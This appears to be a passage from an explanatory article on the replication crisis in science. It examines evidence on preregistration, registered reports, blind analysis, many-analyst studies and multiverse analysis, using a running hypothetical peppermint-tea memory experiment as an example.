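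Vu and Faridani's formula, which uses little more than the published test statistics, predicted replication about as well as the expert markets across the three fields, with a Brier score of 0.216 against their 0.220. Experts may therefore be relying largely on the strength of the reported evidence. That strength helps a reader spot a weak result but not a selected one, because a p-value of 0.04 looks the same whether the tea psychologist planned that one test or picked the best of four.

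## Do preregistration and registered reports reduce the problem?

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and an analysis plan with a time stamp before seeing the data. If the tea psychologist had publicly preregistered her experiment, a reader could check whether her p-value came from the one test she planned or from the best of four. Preregistration limits the choices a researcher can make after seeing the data. A registered report does this too, and it also prevents the journal from selecting articles by their results, because the journal reviews the article and accepts it in principle before the results exist.

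Preregistration and registered reports are both older than the replication crisis. Medical researchers set up registries of clinical trials in the 1960s to help recruit patients, and later realised that the registries also exposed trials whose results were never published. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of registered reports from 1976 to 1992. Psychologists began filing study plans on the Open Science Framework, a public website, in 2012, and the journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013.

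Uptake varies widely between fields. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, searched 19 economics journals and found seven papers with a preregistered experiment in 2017 and 190 in 2023. Of the 519 experimental economists they surveyed, 86 percent had preregistered at least one study, mainly to signal credibility or satisfy journals. But Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, found that only 26 of 515 articles linking brain measurements to psychological traits mentioned a preregistration. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports a rate of about 2 percent in autism research.

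### The tea experiment under each system

Before recruiting anyone, the psychologist fills in a form on a public registry. She predicts that students who drink peppermint tea will recall more words than students who drink warm water. She plans to test 64 students in each group, for 80 percent power. She will count the words each student recalls after an hour, leave out anyone who falls asleep, and run one test at a threshold of 0.05. The registry dates the form and publishes it.

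She also gives the students memory tests for faces, numbers and stories. If tea does nothing, following the plan keeps her false-positive rate at 5 percent. Reporting whichever of the four tests worked would raise it to about 19 percent if the tests were independent. Suppose the word test gives a p-value of 0.30 and the face test 0.02. She can still report the result for faces, but she has to call it exploratory, and anyone who reads the registration can see that she had not planned to rely on it.

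Preregistering a study does not ensure that its results are published. The researcher may decide that a null result is not worth writing up, or a journal may reject it. In the earlier example of a field that tests 1,000 hypotheses, preregistration would cut the false positives from 270 to 45. But if journals print only significant results, readers see 125 positive findings and none of the other 875 results.

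For a registered report, she sends the journal her introduction, methods and analysis plan before she recruits anyone, so the reviewers can still change the experiment. One of them might suggest comparing peppermint with another herbal tea, because students can tell tea from warm water and may try harder if they think they got the drink being tested. She agrees, the journal accepts the article in principle, and she runs the study. Reviewers then check that she kept to the plan and that her conclusions follow from the data, but they cannot reject the article on the grounds that the tea did not work.

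If all 1,000 studies went through this process, 36 percent of the positive findings would still be false, since neither system makes the hypotheses more likely to be true. But readers would see how rare positive findings were, and the average reported effect would no longer be inflated. The small tea experiments, for instance, would report an average gap of two words, which is the true gap, instead of 3.4.

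A journal can avoid selecting studies by their results without limiting the researchers' choices in analysis. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted *The N250 event-related potential as an index of face familiarity*, a replication with 16 participants, without seeing the results, although the researchers had already analysed the data. They registered the accepted version afterwards. The registration therefore shows that the journal did not choose the article for its outcome, but not that the researchers chose their analysis before seeing the data.

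### Heart trials and parapsychology

The best-known evidence that registration works comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, before publication.

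Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations for the decline in positive results. About 60 percent of trials used placebos in both periods, so the decline probably didn't come from later trials comparing new drugs with effective older ones instead. Drug companies helped with nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more common.

Their strongest evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in almost half of these trials, not far below the 57 percent of the earlier period.

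The comparison between periods is weaker because registration was not the only thing that changed. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so their organisers registered studies already under way. The outcomes also differed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which drugs can change fairly easily. Of the later trials, 21 counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, which are harder to prevent. This difference probably explains some of the drop from 57 to 8 percent.

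Parapsychology is a convenient field for testing preregistration because most scientists believe psychic effects don't exist, which would make every positive result false. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at Edinburgh University has run a registry for parapsychology studies since 2012. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared 38 registered studies with 71 unregistered papers in the same journals. The registered studies found support for 16 percent of their 100 hypotheses, while the unregistered papers found support for 46.6 percent of their 204. At least one hypothesis was supported in 33 percent of the registered experiments and 63 percent of the unregistered ones.

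Researchers chose whether to register, so the two groups may also differ in quality or sample size. Wiseman and Watt took the results of registered studies from the registry as well as from journals, whereas the unregistered studies were all published, so some of the gap may reflect publication bias rather than p-hacking. Watt also helped to found the registry. If psychic abilities do not exist, 16 percent is still about three times the rate expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt think this could be due to faults that no analysis plan can fix, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up ordinary sensory cues.

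### Matched studies in psychology and economics

In mainstream psychology, the closest comparison found no such gap. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, examined 193 preregistered studies that had earned a prize or a journal's badge for preregistration. It paired each one with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects. But 69 percent of their results were significant, against 68 percent in the unregistered studies, and their effects were not detectably smaller. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more than twice as many justified their sample size with a power calculation.

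The study does not rule out a modest benefit. The estimated effects, measured as correlations, were 0.04 smaller in the preregistered studies, with a margin of error from 0.12 smaller to 0.04 larger. The same editors had also accepted both groups of studies, and they may prefer significant results whether or not a study is preregistered. The main hypothesis of an unregistered article is often unclear, so van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every test in the results section. Researchers who count only the main hypothesis have found that 79 to 96 percent of ordinary psychology articles report positive results. Including minor tests may have diluted the results that p-hacking affects most.

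Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 economics journals. They found no less of a pile-up of results just past the significance threshold in the 83 preregistered articles than in the rest. But the 44 preregistered articles that had filed an analysis plan showed less sign of both p-hacking and publication bias than the 39 that had not, at least around the 0.05 threshold.

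The American Economic Association's trial registry asks for a few basic details and makes the analysis plan optional. About half of those who register include one. Brodeur and colleagues think many readers don't know this and trust any article with a registration number. But their evidence that plans help comes from 44 articles whose authors chose to write one, and they warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. They also call their own study exploratory, because they wrote its plan after collecting the test statistics and cannot prove that they had not yet analysed them.

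Wiseman and Watt suggest that scrutiny explains why some registries seem to work and others do not. The Edinburgh registry reviews each plan for a confirmatory study, and its administrators have asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers cannot hide or alter a plan after the registry accepts it. On the large psychology registries, nobody checks the plans before they go online. Wiseman and Watt's explanation also fits the findings in economics, but it is a conjecture based on a few studies in very different fields.

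In the brain studies that Wacker and colleagues reviewed, 81 percent of the preregistered articles reported at least one significant association, compared with 97 percent of the others. Only 46 percent of the preregistered articles reported a significant association that had been preregistered. So many of the positive findings in a preregistered article may come from outside its plan, and readers have to check which ones do.

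### Why plans fail to bind researchers

The most common problem is vague plans. A plan to "compare memory in the two groups, excluding outliers" leaves the tea psychologist free to decide later which memory test counts and how extreme a score must be to be excluded. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, found that forms with detailed questions limited researchers' choices more than open-ended forms did, but neither kind removed all of those choices. Two people reading the same plan agreed only 14 percent of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

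Preregistration forms are hard to compare well. Data Colada, a blog by the psychologists Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, criticised one comparison of two popular forms because most of the plans on one form came from a competition that had selected them for being informative, while the plans on the other came from ordinary published papers.

Preregistrations also omit choices that researchers don't know they will face. The philosopher Maziarz describes a Dutch study that observed medical researchers running a preregistered trial. The trial's researchers made some decisions without noticing an alternative, so they could not have put them in the plan. Such omissions are especially likely with complicated data. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of studies that record electrical activity in the brain, found that 4 percent of studies mentioned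 a preregistration but only 2 percent had one that covered the analysis of the recordings. The share among new studies had risen to 15 percent by 2025.

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans, and they don't always disclose it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first 27 studies to receive a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. The original researchers had followed their plans completely in two studies, disclosed every change in one, and disclosed none in nine. Wiseman and Watt note that about a third of published articles on clinical trials have a different primary outcome from the one the researchers registered.

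Peter Clayson of the University of South Florida and his colleagues did a larger check on studies that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp. They found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers, and compared each paper with its plan on eight points, such as sample size and rules for excluding data. Only 15 of the 92 papers fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60 percent of what the researchers had registered. Clayson says in *Null and Noteworthy*, a neuroscience newsletter from The Transmitter, that he doesn't suspect fraud. He thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference.

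Departing from the plan is not necessarily a QRP. If the memory test turns out to be so easy that everyone gets full marks, the tea psychologist should use another one and say so. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own plan by excluding predictions that there would be no effect, and reported the result with and without them. Most economists surveyed by Imai and colleagues thought researchers should be free to depart from a plan as much as they like if they document and justify the changes.

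But somebody has to compare the paper with the plan. In the same survey, 70 percent of respondents said they checked plans at least some of the time when reviewing articles, and they disagreed about who should do the checking. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an article about pledges whose abstract calls the study preregistered, although the article's statistical evidence does not come from the registered analysis and the article does not disclose this. Outsiders found the mismatch because the plan was public, but a reader who trusted the word "pre-registered" would have missed it.

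Plans also usually lack code. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, argues that a plan written in words leaves room for p-hacking even in a simple correlation. Suppose the tea psychologist plans to correlate hours of sleep with words recalled. She still has to decide which of two common formulas to use, what to do with students who did not answer the question about sleep, and whether to count naps. Including the analysis code in the plan would settle these choices, or at least show which ones she has not made. If a language model will do part of the analysis, she would also have to specify the model and its instructions in advance.

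Gelman, who helped to describe the garden of forking paths, recommends something similar for a reason unrelated to p-hacking. In *Why I like preregistration* (2025), he explains that he values it because planning a study makes him imagine a world in which the effect has a certain size, generate fake data from that world, and try out his analysis on them. A researcher who does this has working code before collecting any data, and may discover that the planned experiment is too small to detect the effect.

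Finally, some researchers write their plans after a trial run or after collecting part of the data. A trial run is harmless if the planned test then uses new people. If the tea psychologist tries six drinks on small groups, picks the most promising one and registers a study of it with 128 new students, her false-positive rate in that study is 5 percent. The rate goes up if she also counts the students from the trial run, whose good scores led her to choose the drink, or if she registers five studies and publishes only the one that worked. In the brain studies, researchers reported in 15 of the 26 preregistered articles that they had already collected at least some of the data when they registered.

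A set of preregistered studies can still look suspicious. Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl published seven preregistered experiments in 2023 on whether walking through a virtual doorway weakens the effect of an irrelevant number on people's later estimates. All seven gave significant results, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Gregory Francis argued in 2024 that such a run was improbable. In a blog post, *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected*, Schimmack estimated the experiments' average power at 13 percent, with a margin of error from 5 to 57 percent. Even at 57 percent, all seven would succeed only about 2 percent of the time.

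The researchers replied that they had reported every study they registered, that they had repeated the finding with a larger sample, and that such tests give false alarms when critics apply them to hand-picked articles. Schimmack accepts that his calculations do not prove the findings false or identify a cause. If the researchers did publish every registered study and follow every plan, selection cannot explain the streak, and the most natural explanation is a small real effect with some luck.

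### A retracted study of good practice

In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an article by John Protzko and colleagues claiming that high replicability was achievable. Over six years, laboratories at UC Santa Barbara, Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Virginia had discovered 16 new findings and repeated one another's experiments. They preregistered their studies, used large samples and copied one another's methods closely. About 86 percent of the replications succeeded, compared with about half in the large projects described earlier. In a university press release, one of the researchers called this "an existence proof". Protzko's co-authors included Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

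Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then showed that the researchers had planned the individual experiments in advance but not the analysis behind the article's title. After investigating for more than seven months, the journal retracted the article in September 2024. The retraction notice listed misstated hypotheses, an incorrect claim that the main analyses were preregistered, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

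In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the case for the journal. She found that the article was inconsistent about whether the original discoveries were the small pilot studies or the larger studies that followed, although its claim of high replicability depended on which ones counted. According to the article, the pilots were preregistered too, but she could find only a handful of their plans. Two reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots before publication. A commenter on her post, apparently one of the two critics, says the project's original purpose was to find out whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study.

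The authors said they planned a new version of the article and seemed to dispute some of the journal's objections. Gelman commented that if these faults were enough for a retraction, journals would retract huge numbers of papers every month, and that this article was held to a higher standard. Another commenter was uneasy that the journal had cited problems its own reviewers had raised before it accepted the article.

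The retraction does not show that the 16 findings are false, and the preregistered tests are still evidence for them. But the researchers chose how to measure replicability across the whole project after seeing the data. The case also shows how easily readers and reviewers can take a claim of preregistration on trust. Hullman had thought that open-science practices were at worst harmless, but after this case she concluded that advocates were overselling them.

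### Would a perfect plan be enough?

Better plans could in principle fix most of these failures. But in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Maziarz argues that a field could still fill up with unreliable results even if every plan fixed every step, allowed only one interpretation and ruled out anything else.

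Maziarz argues that journals reward novelty, so once a positive finding is well known, a study that contradicts it can be as publishable as the original. He also argues that results depend on small differences in design and analysis, many of them equally defensible. Researchers who know their field can guess which choices will produce the result they want and preregister those, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For example, a company can enrol only the patients most likely to respond to its drug. It can also give the comparison group a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects, which would make patients in that group more likely to believe they were getting the real drug, and so to feel better. Each plan is honest and each team follows it, but taken together the teams are trying different analyses until something publishable turns up, which is how Stefan and Schönbrodt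 define p-hacking.

The argument works better for some cases than for others. Suppose tea has no effect in any version of the experiment, and 20 teams each preregister a different version. About one will get a false positive, just as if all 20 had used the same design, so varying the design doesn't help. It does help if a design is biased, for instance because students expect tea to help and the comparison drink is obviously just water. It also helps if tea works for tired students and not for others, but then the teams got different answers because they asked different questions.

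Defenders of preregistration also tend to make weaker claims than the one Maziarz rejects. Lakens argues that a plan lets other people judge whether a test could have proved the prediction wrong. Tom Hardwicke and Wagenmakers argue that preregistration reduces bias to the extent that it actually restricts the researcher's choices. Neither claim implies that studies with different designs will agree. Mark Rubin objects that a plan helps readers judge a test only if researchers are not allowed to depart from it, and that researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways.

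Maziarz concludes from a review of the evidence that preregistration reduces publication bias somewhat and makes p-hacking harder, by an amount that depends on how strict the plans are. Lakens thinks it is too early for a fair test, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. That may be true, but then disappointing results can always be blamed on poor plans. Anyone who advises journals to require preregistration has to consider the plans researchers actually write.

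Registered reports also make pre-hacking less tempting, because the journal has to accept the design before anyone knows whether the results will contradict earlier work. Editors could still favour designs that seem likely to produce surprising results.

### What registered reports have achieved

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Lakens published the most cited comparison of registered reports with ordinary articles. In psychology, the data supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of 71 registered reports and 96 percent of 152 ordinary articles. The higher rate is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles had been true, studies with 80 percent power would have confirmed only about 80 percent of them.

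Two other comparisons, by Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz in 2019 and by Allison Toth and colleagues in 2021, grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies and found smaller gaps. *Registered reports*, an earlier article by Wiseman and colleagues, examined the parapsychology journal that had tried the format in the 1970s.

| Comparison | What the registered group contained | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other |
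|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| *Registered reports* | Early registered reports in parapsychology | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both formats | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both formats | 64% | 79% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Parapsychology plans that a registry had reviewed | 16% | 46.6% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Plans that nobody had reviewed | 69% | 68% |

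The table supports the idea that outside review matters, since the only comparison without a gap is also the only one limited to plans that nobody had reviewed. But the sizes of the gaps are not comparable, because the studies counted positive results differently. Scheel and colleagues counted partly positive results as positive, which helps to explain why they found 96 percent for ordinary articles and others found much less.

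The biggest difficulty is that authors choose the format. A researcher who expects a clean positive result has little reason to wait for an extra round of review. One who doubts an effect, or wants to repeat someone else's study, benefits most from a promise to publish whatever the result. More than half of the registered reports that Scheel and colleagues examined were replications. About half of the rest had positive results, still far below 96 percent, but their authors may also have picked riskier hypotheses. Small samples are unlikely to explain the gap, because journals that offer the format often demand high power, which should make positive results more common.

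For a 2021 study of research quality, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review published articles, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary articles, without telling them the study's purpose. The registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, by an average of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to 4. The difference was nearly a full point for the rigour of the methods and of the analysis but close to zero for novelty, which goes against the common worry that the format produces dull research. Here too, though, the authors had chosen the format, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose it. Several members of the team worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports.

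More recent evidence is less favorable. Clayson's EEG study included both registered reports and ordinary preregistrations, and few of the published papers matched their plans. The study was itself a registered report and listed its departures from its plan. Reviewers who accept a study in advance are well placed to catch such changes, but only if they reread the plan when the results come in.

### Hiding the results from the analyst

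Analysis plans are hard to write for messy data, because the best way to clean the data often depends on problems that nobody can foresee. Blind analysis avoids this difficulty because the researcher makes every decision on the real data, with the results hidden until she has finished. Physicists have used the method for decades.

In the tea experiment, an assistant could randomly shuffle the labels "tea" and "water" among the students before handing over the scores. Renaming the groups A and B would not be enough, because the psychologist would still see where the gap was largest. With shuffled labels, she can check for typing errors, decide what to do about students who fell asleep, and choose between the morning and afternoon sessions. If she picks the session with the bigger gap, she is responding to noise unrelated to who drank tea. When the assistant restores the true labels, her test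 has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, instead of the 9.75 percent she had when she could see the real gap. This addresses the forking-paths problem directly, because her choices can no longer depend on the result.

Blind analysis relies on trust, since an analyst who dislikes the result can quietly start again. It also does nothing about studies that stay unpublished. Wacker and colleagues reviewed 515 brain studies and found none that reported using blind analysis, though they consider it well suited to data that go through many cleaning steps.

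Another option is to hold back some of the data for a final test. The psychologist could freely explore the scores of 64 of her 128 students, settle on one analysis, and then run it once on the other 64. The final test would have less power, so if tea adds two words, her chance of detecting the effect is about 50 percent, instead of 80 percent with all 128 students. Holding back data is therefore more practical in fields with very large data sets.

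The method works only if she uses the held-back half once. Wacker and colleagues point out that a researcher with access to both halves can try one analysis after another and report the one that gives a significant result in both. A useless tea will give a significant gap in the same direction in both halves only about one time in 800, so a reader would take such a result as strong evidence. But if she tries 40 independent analyses of a useless tea, the chance that at least one gives this result is about 5 percent. Wacker and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering the complete analysis before opening the held-back data.

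## What happens when many defensible analyses are reported instead of one?

Preregistration commits a researcher to one analysis, but it does not show whether another competent analyst would have planned a different one and got a different answer from the same data. Researchers have measured this directly in many-analyst studies, where many independent teams analyze the same data set to answer the same question. Someone working alone can do something similar with a multiverse analysis, running all the defensible analyses of a question and reporting the whole range of results.

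### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

The best-known many-analyst study is *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, every team received the same records of players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. The records included a rating of each player's skin tone and his history of games and cards with each referee.

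The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. One source of variation was which other factors the teams adjusted for, such as a player's position. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of these factors. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences.

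Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed most of the variation in results to an ambiguous research question. It could be read as asking whether referees punish darker-skinned players more harshly for the same foul, or whether darker-skinned players get more red cards for any reason, including the positions they play. Teams should adjust for position under the first reading but not the second. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise meaning, the results varied only within a narrow range.

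In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a similar project in neuroscience. They gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles, and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that no two teams prepared the images in the same way. Nearly all the teams gave the same answer to four of the questions, but on the other five, between 21 and 37 percent reported a significant result, so a reader with only one team's article could easily have come away with the minority view. Even teams with opposite answers often had similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage, and much of the disagreement came from the last steps, which turn a map into a yes or a no.

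For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams used the same surveys from many countries, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one, since the data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from housing to pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test.

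Part of the spread in these projects therefore comes from vague questions, which leave a researcher working alone just as much freedom. But vagueness is not the only cause. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of the same policy three times. The teams had few constraints in the first round, a prescribed research design in the second, and both that design and data the organisers had cleaned in the third. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Prescribing the design did not help, largely because many teams failed to follow it exactly. The estimates moved closer together only when the teams also received cleaned data, yet articles usually say little about how their data were cleaned.

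### A hundred published studies, reanalysed

Each of these projects used a single data set that its organisers had picked, so none could show how much analytic choices matter in published research generally. The SCORE programme, which also ran the replications with new data, tried to measure this. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and took one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, and other researchers judged whether their methods were statistically appropriate. The 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses. They received the data and the claim but no instructions about how to test it (Umeå University, *Same data, different answer?*, 2026).

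| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that reached the opposite conclusion | 2% |
| Studies in which every reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |

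The last figure comes from Corvinus University of Budapest (2026), where Szaszi works, and matches the first by coincidence. In the tea experiment, the published gap was three words and the standard deviation was four. A reanalysis would pass the strict test if it found a gap between 2.8 and 3.2 words, and the looser test if it found one between 2.2 and 3.8.

If every reanalysis had the same 74 percent chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree in about 22 percent of studies. The actual figure was 34 percent, which suggests that the disagreement was concentrated in some studies. Observational studies were less robust than experiments, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Conclusions Often Diverge When Hundreds of Researchers Reanalyze the Same Data* (2026). This makes sense, because an experimenter who assigns tea at random can simply compare the two groups, whereas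 someone who surveys tea drinkers has to decide which other habits to adjust for.

Larger samples did not make the results more consistent, and experienced analysts diverged as much as the rest. A larger sample reduces the noise in each estimate, but analysts must still decide, for example, whether to count a student who fell asleep. Aczel says the findings do not call the credibility of earlier research into question, but that a single analysis often understates how uncertain a result is.

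The 100 studies may also be more reliable than the literature they came from. A reanalysis needs the original data, and SCORE researchers could get it for only 24 percent of a sample of 600 papers, the Center for Open Science reports. They repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same numbers for 74 percent and exactly the same for 54 percent. Studies were chosen for Aczel and colleagues' project partly based on whether this check had succeeded.

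A finding that survives every reanalysis can still be false, because all the reanalyses use the same data and share any chance patterns in it. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combines results from across SCORE, compares the reproducibility of claims (whether the same analysis gives the same numbers), their robustness (whether other analyses of the same data agree) and their replicability (whether new data agree). The pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. These estimates are rough, but they don't support treating robustness as a substitute for replication.

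### Spread and selection

Defensible analyses of the same data can give different estimates without anyone using a questionable practice. Suppose 20 independent analysts analyze the tea data differently, and their estimates scatter evenly around two words. A reader who sees only one estimate should be less certain than its p-value suggests, but the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the average of all 20 would be about right. If one analyst runs all 20 analyses and publishes only the largest estimate, the error is always in the same direction, so averaging many such articles does not remove it.

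Aczel and colleagues report that 24 percent of reanalyses found nothing clear and that disagreement almost never strengthened a claim. Selection could explain this pattern, but the pattern could also arise without it. Nearly all published claims are positive, so disagreement could only weaken them, and a result with a p-value of 0.04 may stop being significant after a small, arbitrary change to the analysis.

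Effect sizes are a better guide, because an effect can come out larger on reanalysis as well as smaller. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, repeated and then varied the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They could reproduce more than 85 percent of the claims. In the robustness checks, 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. The median effect was 99 percent of the published size, so nearly as many effects grew as shrank. If researchers had routinely published the largest of many estimates, the median should have been well below 100 percent.

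This is the best evidence that analysis choices in these fields scatter results more than they exaggerate them, but it has limits. A check that starts from the authors' own code and changes one thing at a time may stay close to their choices, and so may miss earlier selection in how they built the data set or chose the question. The articles date from 2022 and 2023, according to Saunders in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, and their authors knew that outsiders could inspect the work. More experienced checking teams also found lower robustness, so less experienced teams may have missed some problems.

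Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined whether teams' views on immigration were related to their estimates in the immigration project. Before seeing any data, participants had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 of 71 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. The groups' simple average estimates barely differed. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams gave more positive estimates of immigration's effect on support for social programmes, with a p-value of 0.008. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

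Five design choices together accounted for about two thirds of this gap, including whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals. Participants who reviewed the designs without seeing the results gave lower ratings to both pro- and anti-immigration teams than to moderate teams. But Borjas and Breznau had no record of analyses that teams tried and abandoned, so they could not tell whether teams had leaned towards results they liked or had simply held different views about measurement.

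Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who had reanalysed the red-card data, also challenged this study. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they reproduced the numbers but traced the result to the coding of disciplines. The statistical model compared teams within the same disciplinary category. Four teams were each alone in their category, so their 80 estimates did not count towards the result. Those estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), called the claim of a coding error false and saw no reason to correct their conclusions.

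The evidence of a political slant is therefore weak. The unadjusted gap was small, the adjusted gap depends on a disputed coding decision, and prior beliefs did not readily explain the results of the red-card study either. But people who join a many-analyst study do not need a significant result to get published. Their behaviour shows how far honest analysts can diverge, and it is weaker evidence of what they do when their careers depend on the result.

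### Eight analyses of the tea experiment

Multiverse analysis lets one researcher see how much results vary across defensible analyses, without recruiting other analysts. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced it in 2016, using Durante's study of ovulation, religion and politics as their example. They listed the reasonable options for each choice in preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile and which women to count as single, and ran the analysis on every combination. Several of the original findings depended heavily on these choices.

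The tea experiment shows the steps. The psychologist writes down three choices that she could have made differently in her original analysis:

- Two water drinkers fell asleep during the hour and remembered very little. She can keep them or leave them out.
- Some students wrote "boat" when the word was "ship". She can count such near misses or not.
- Tea drinkers happened to have slept slightly longer the night before. She can adjust for this or not.

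Three choices with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. She runs all of them and sorts the results by size.

| Sleepers | Near misses | Previous night's sleep | Gap in words | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Not counted | Not adjusted | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Keep | Counted | Not adjusted | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| Keep | Not counted | Adjusted | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| Keep | Counted | Adjusted | 2.3 | 0.07 |
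| Leave out | Not counted | Not adjusted | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| Leave out | Counted | Not adjusted | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| Leave out | Not counted | Adjusted | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Leave out | Counted | Adjusted | 1.5 | 0.21 |

Tea comes out ahead in all eight rows of the table, but only three of the gaps are significant, and the published gap is the largest. Leaving out the two sleepers matters most. It always lowers the gap by 0.8 words, while each of the other choices lowers it by 0.3 or 0.4. Any debate about the tea effect should therefore start with whether to exclude the sleepers.

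Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a closely related method, the specification curve, in 2020. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, such as a row of the table. The researcher plots the estimates in order of size, usually with a panel underneath that marks the choices behind each one, and then tests the whole set together. The joint test is needed because all eight results come from the same 40 students, so if one is a fluke, the others probably are too.

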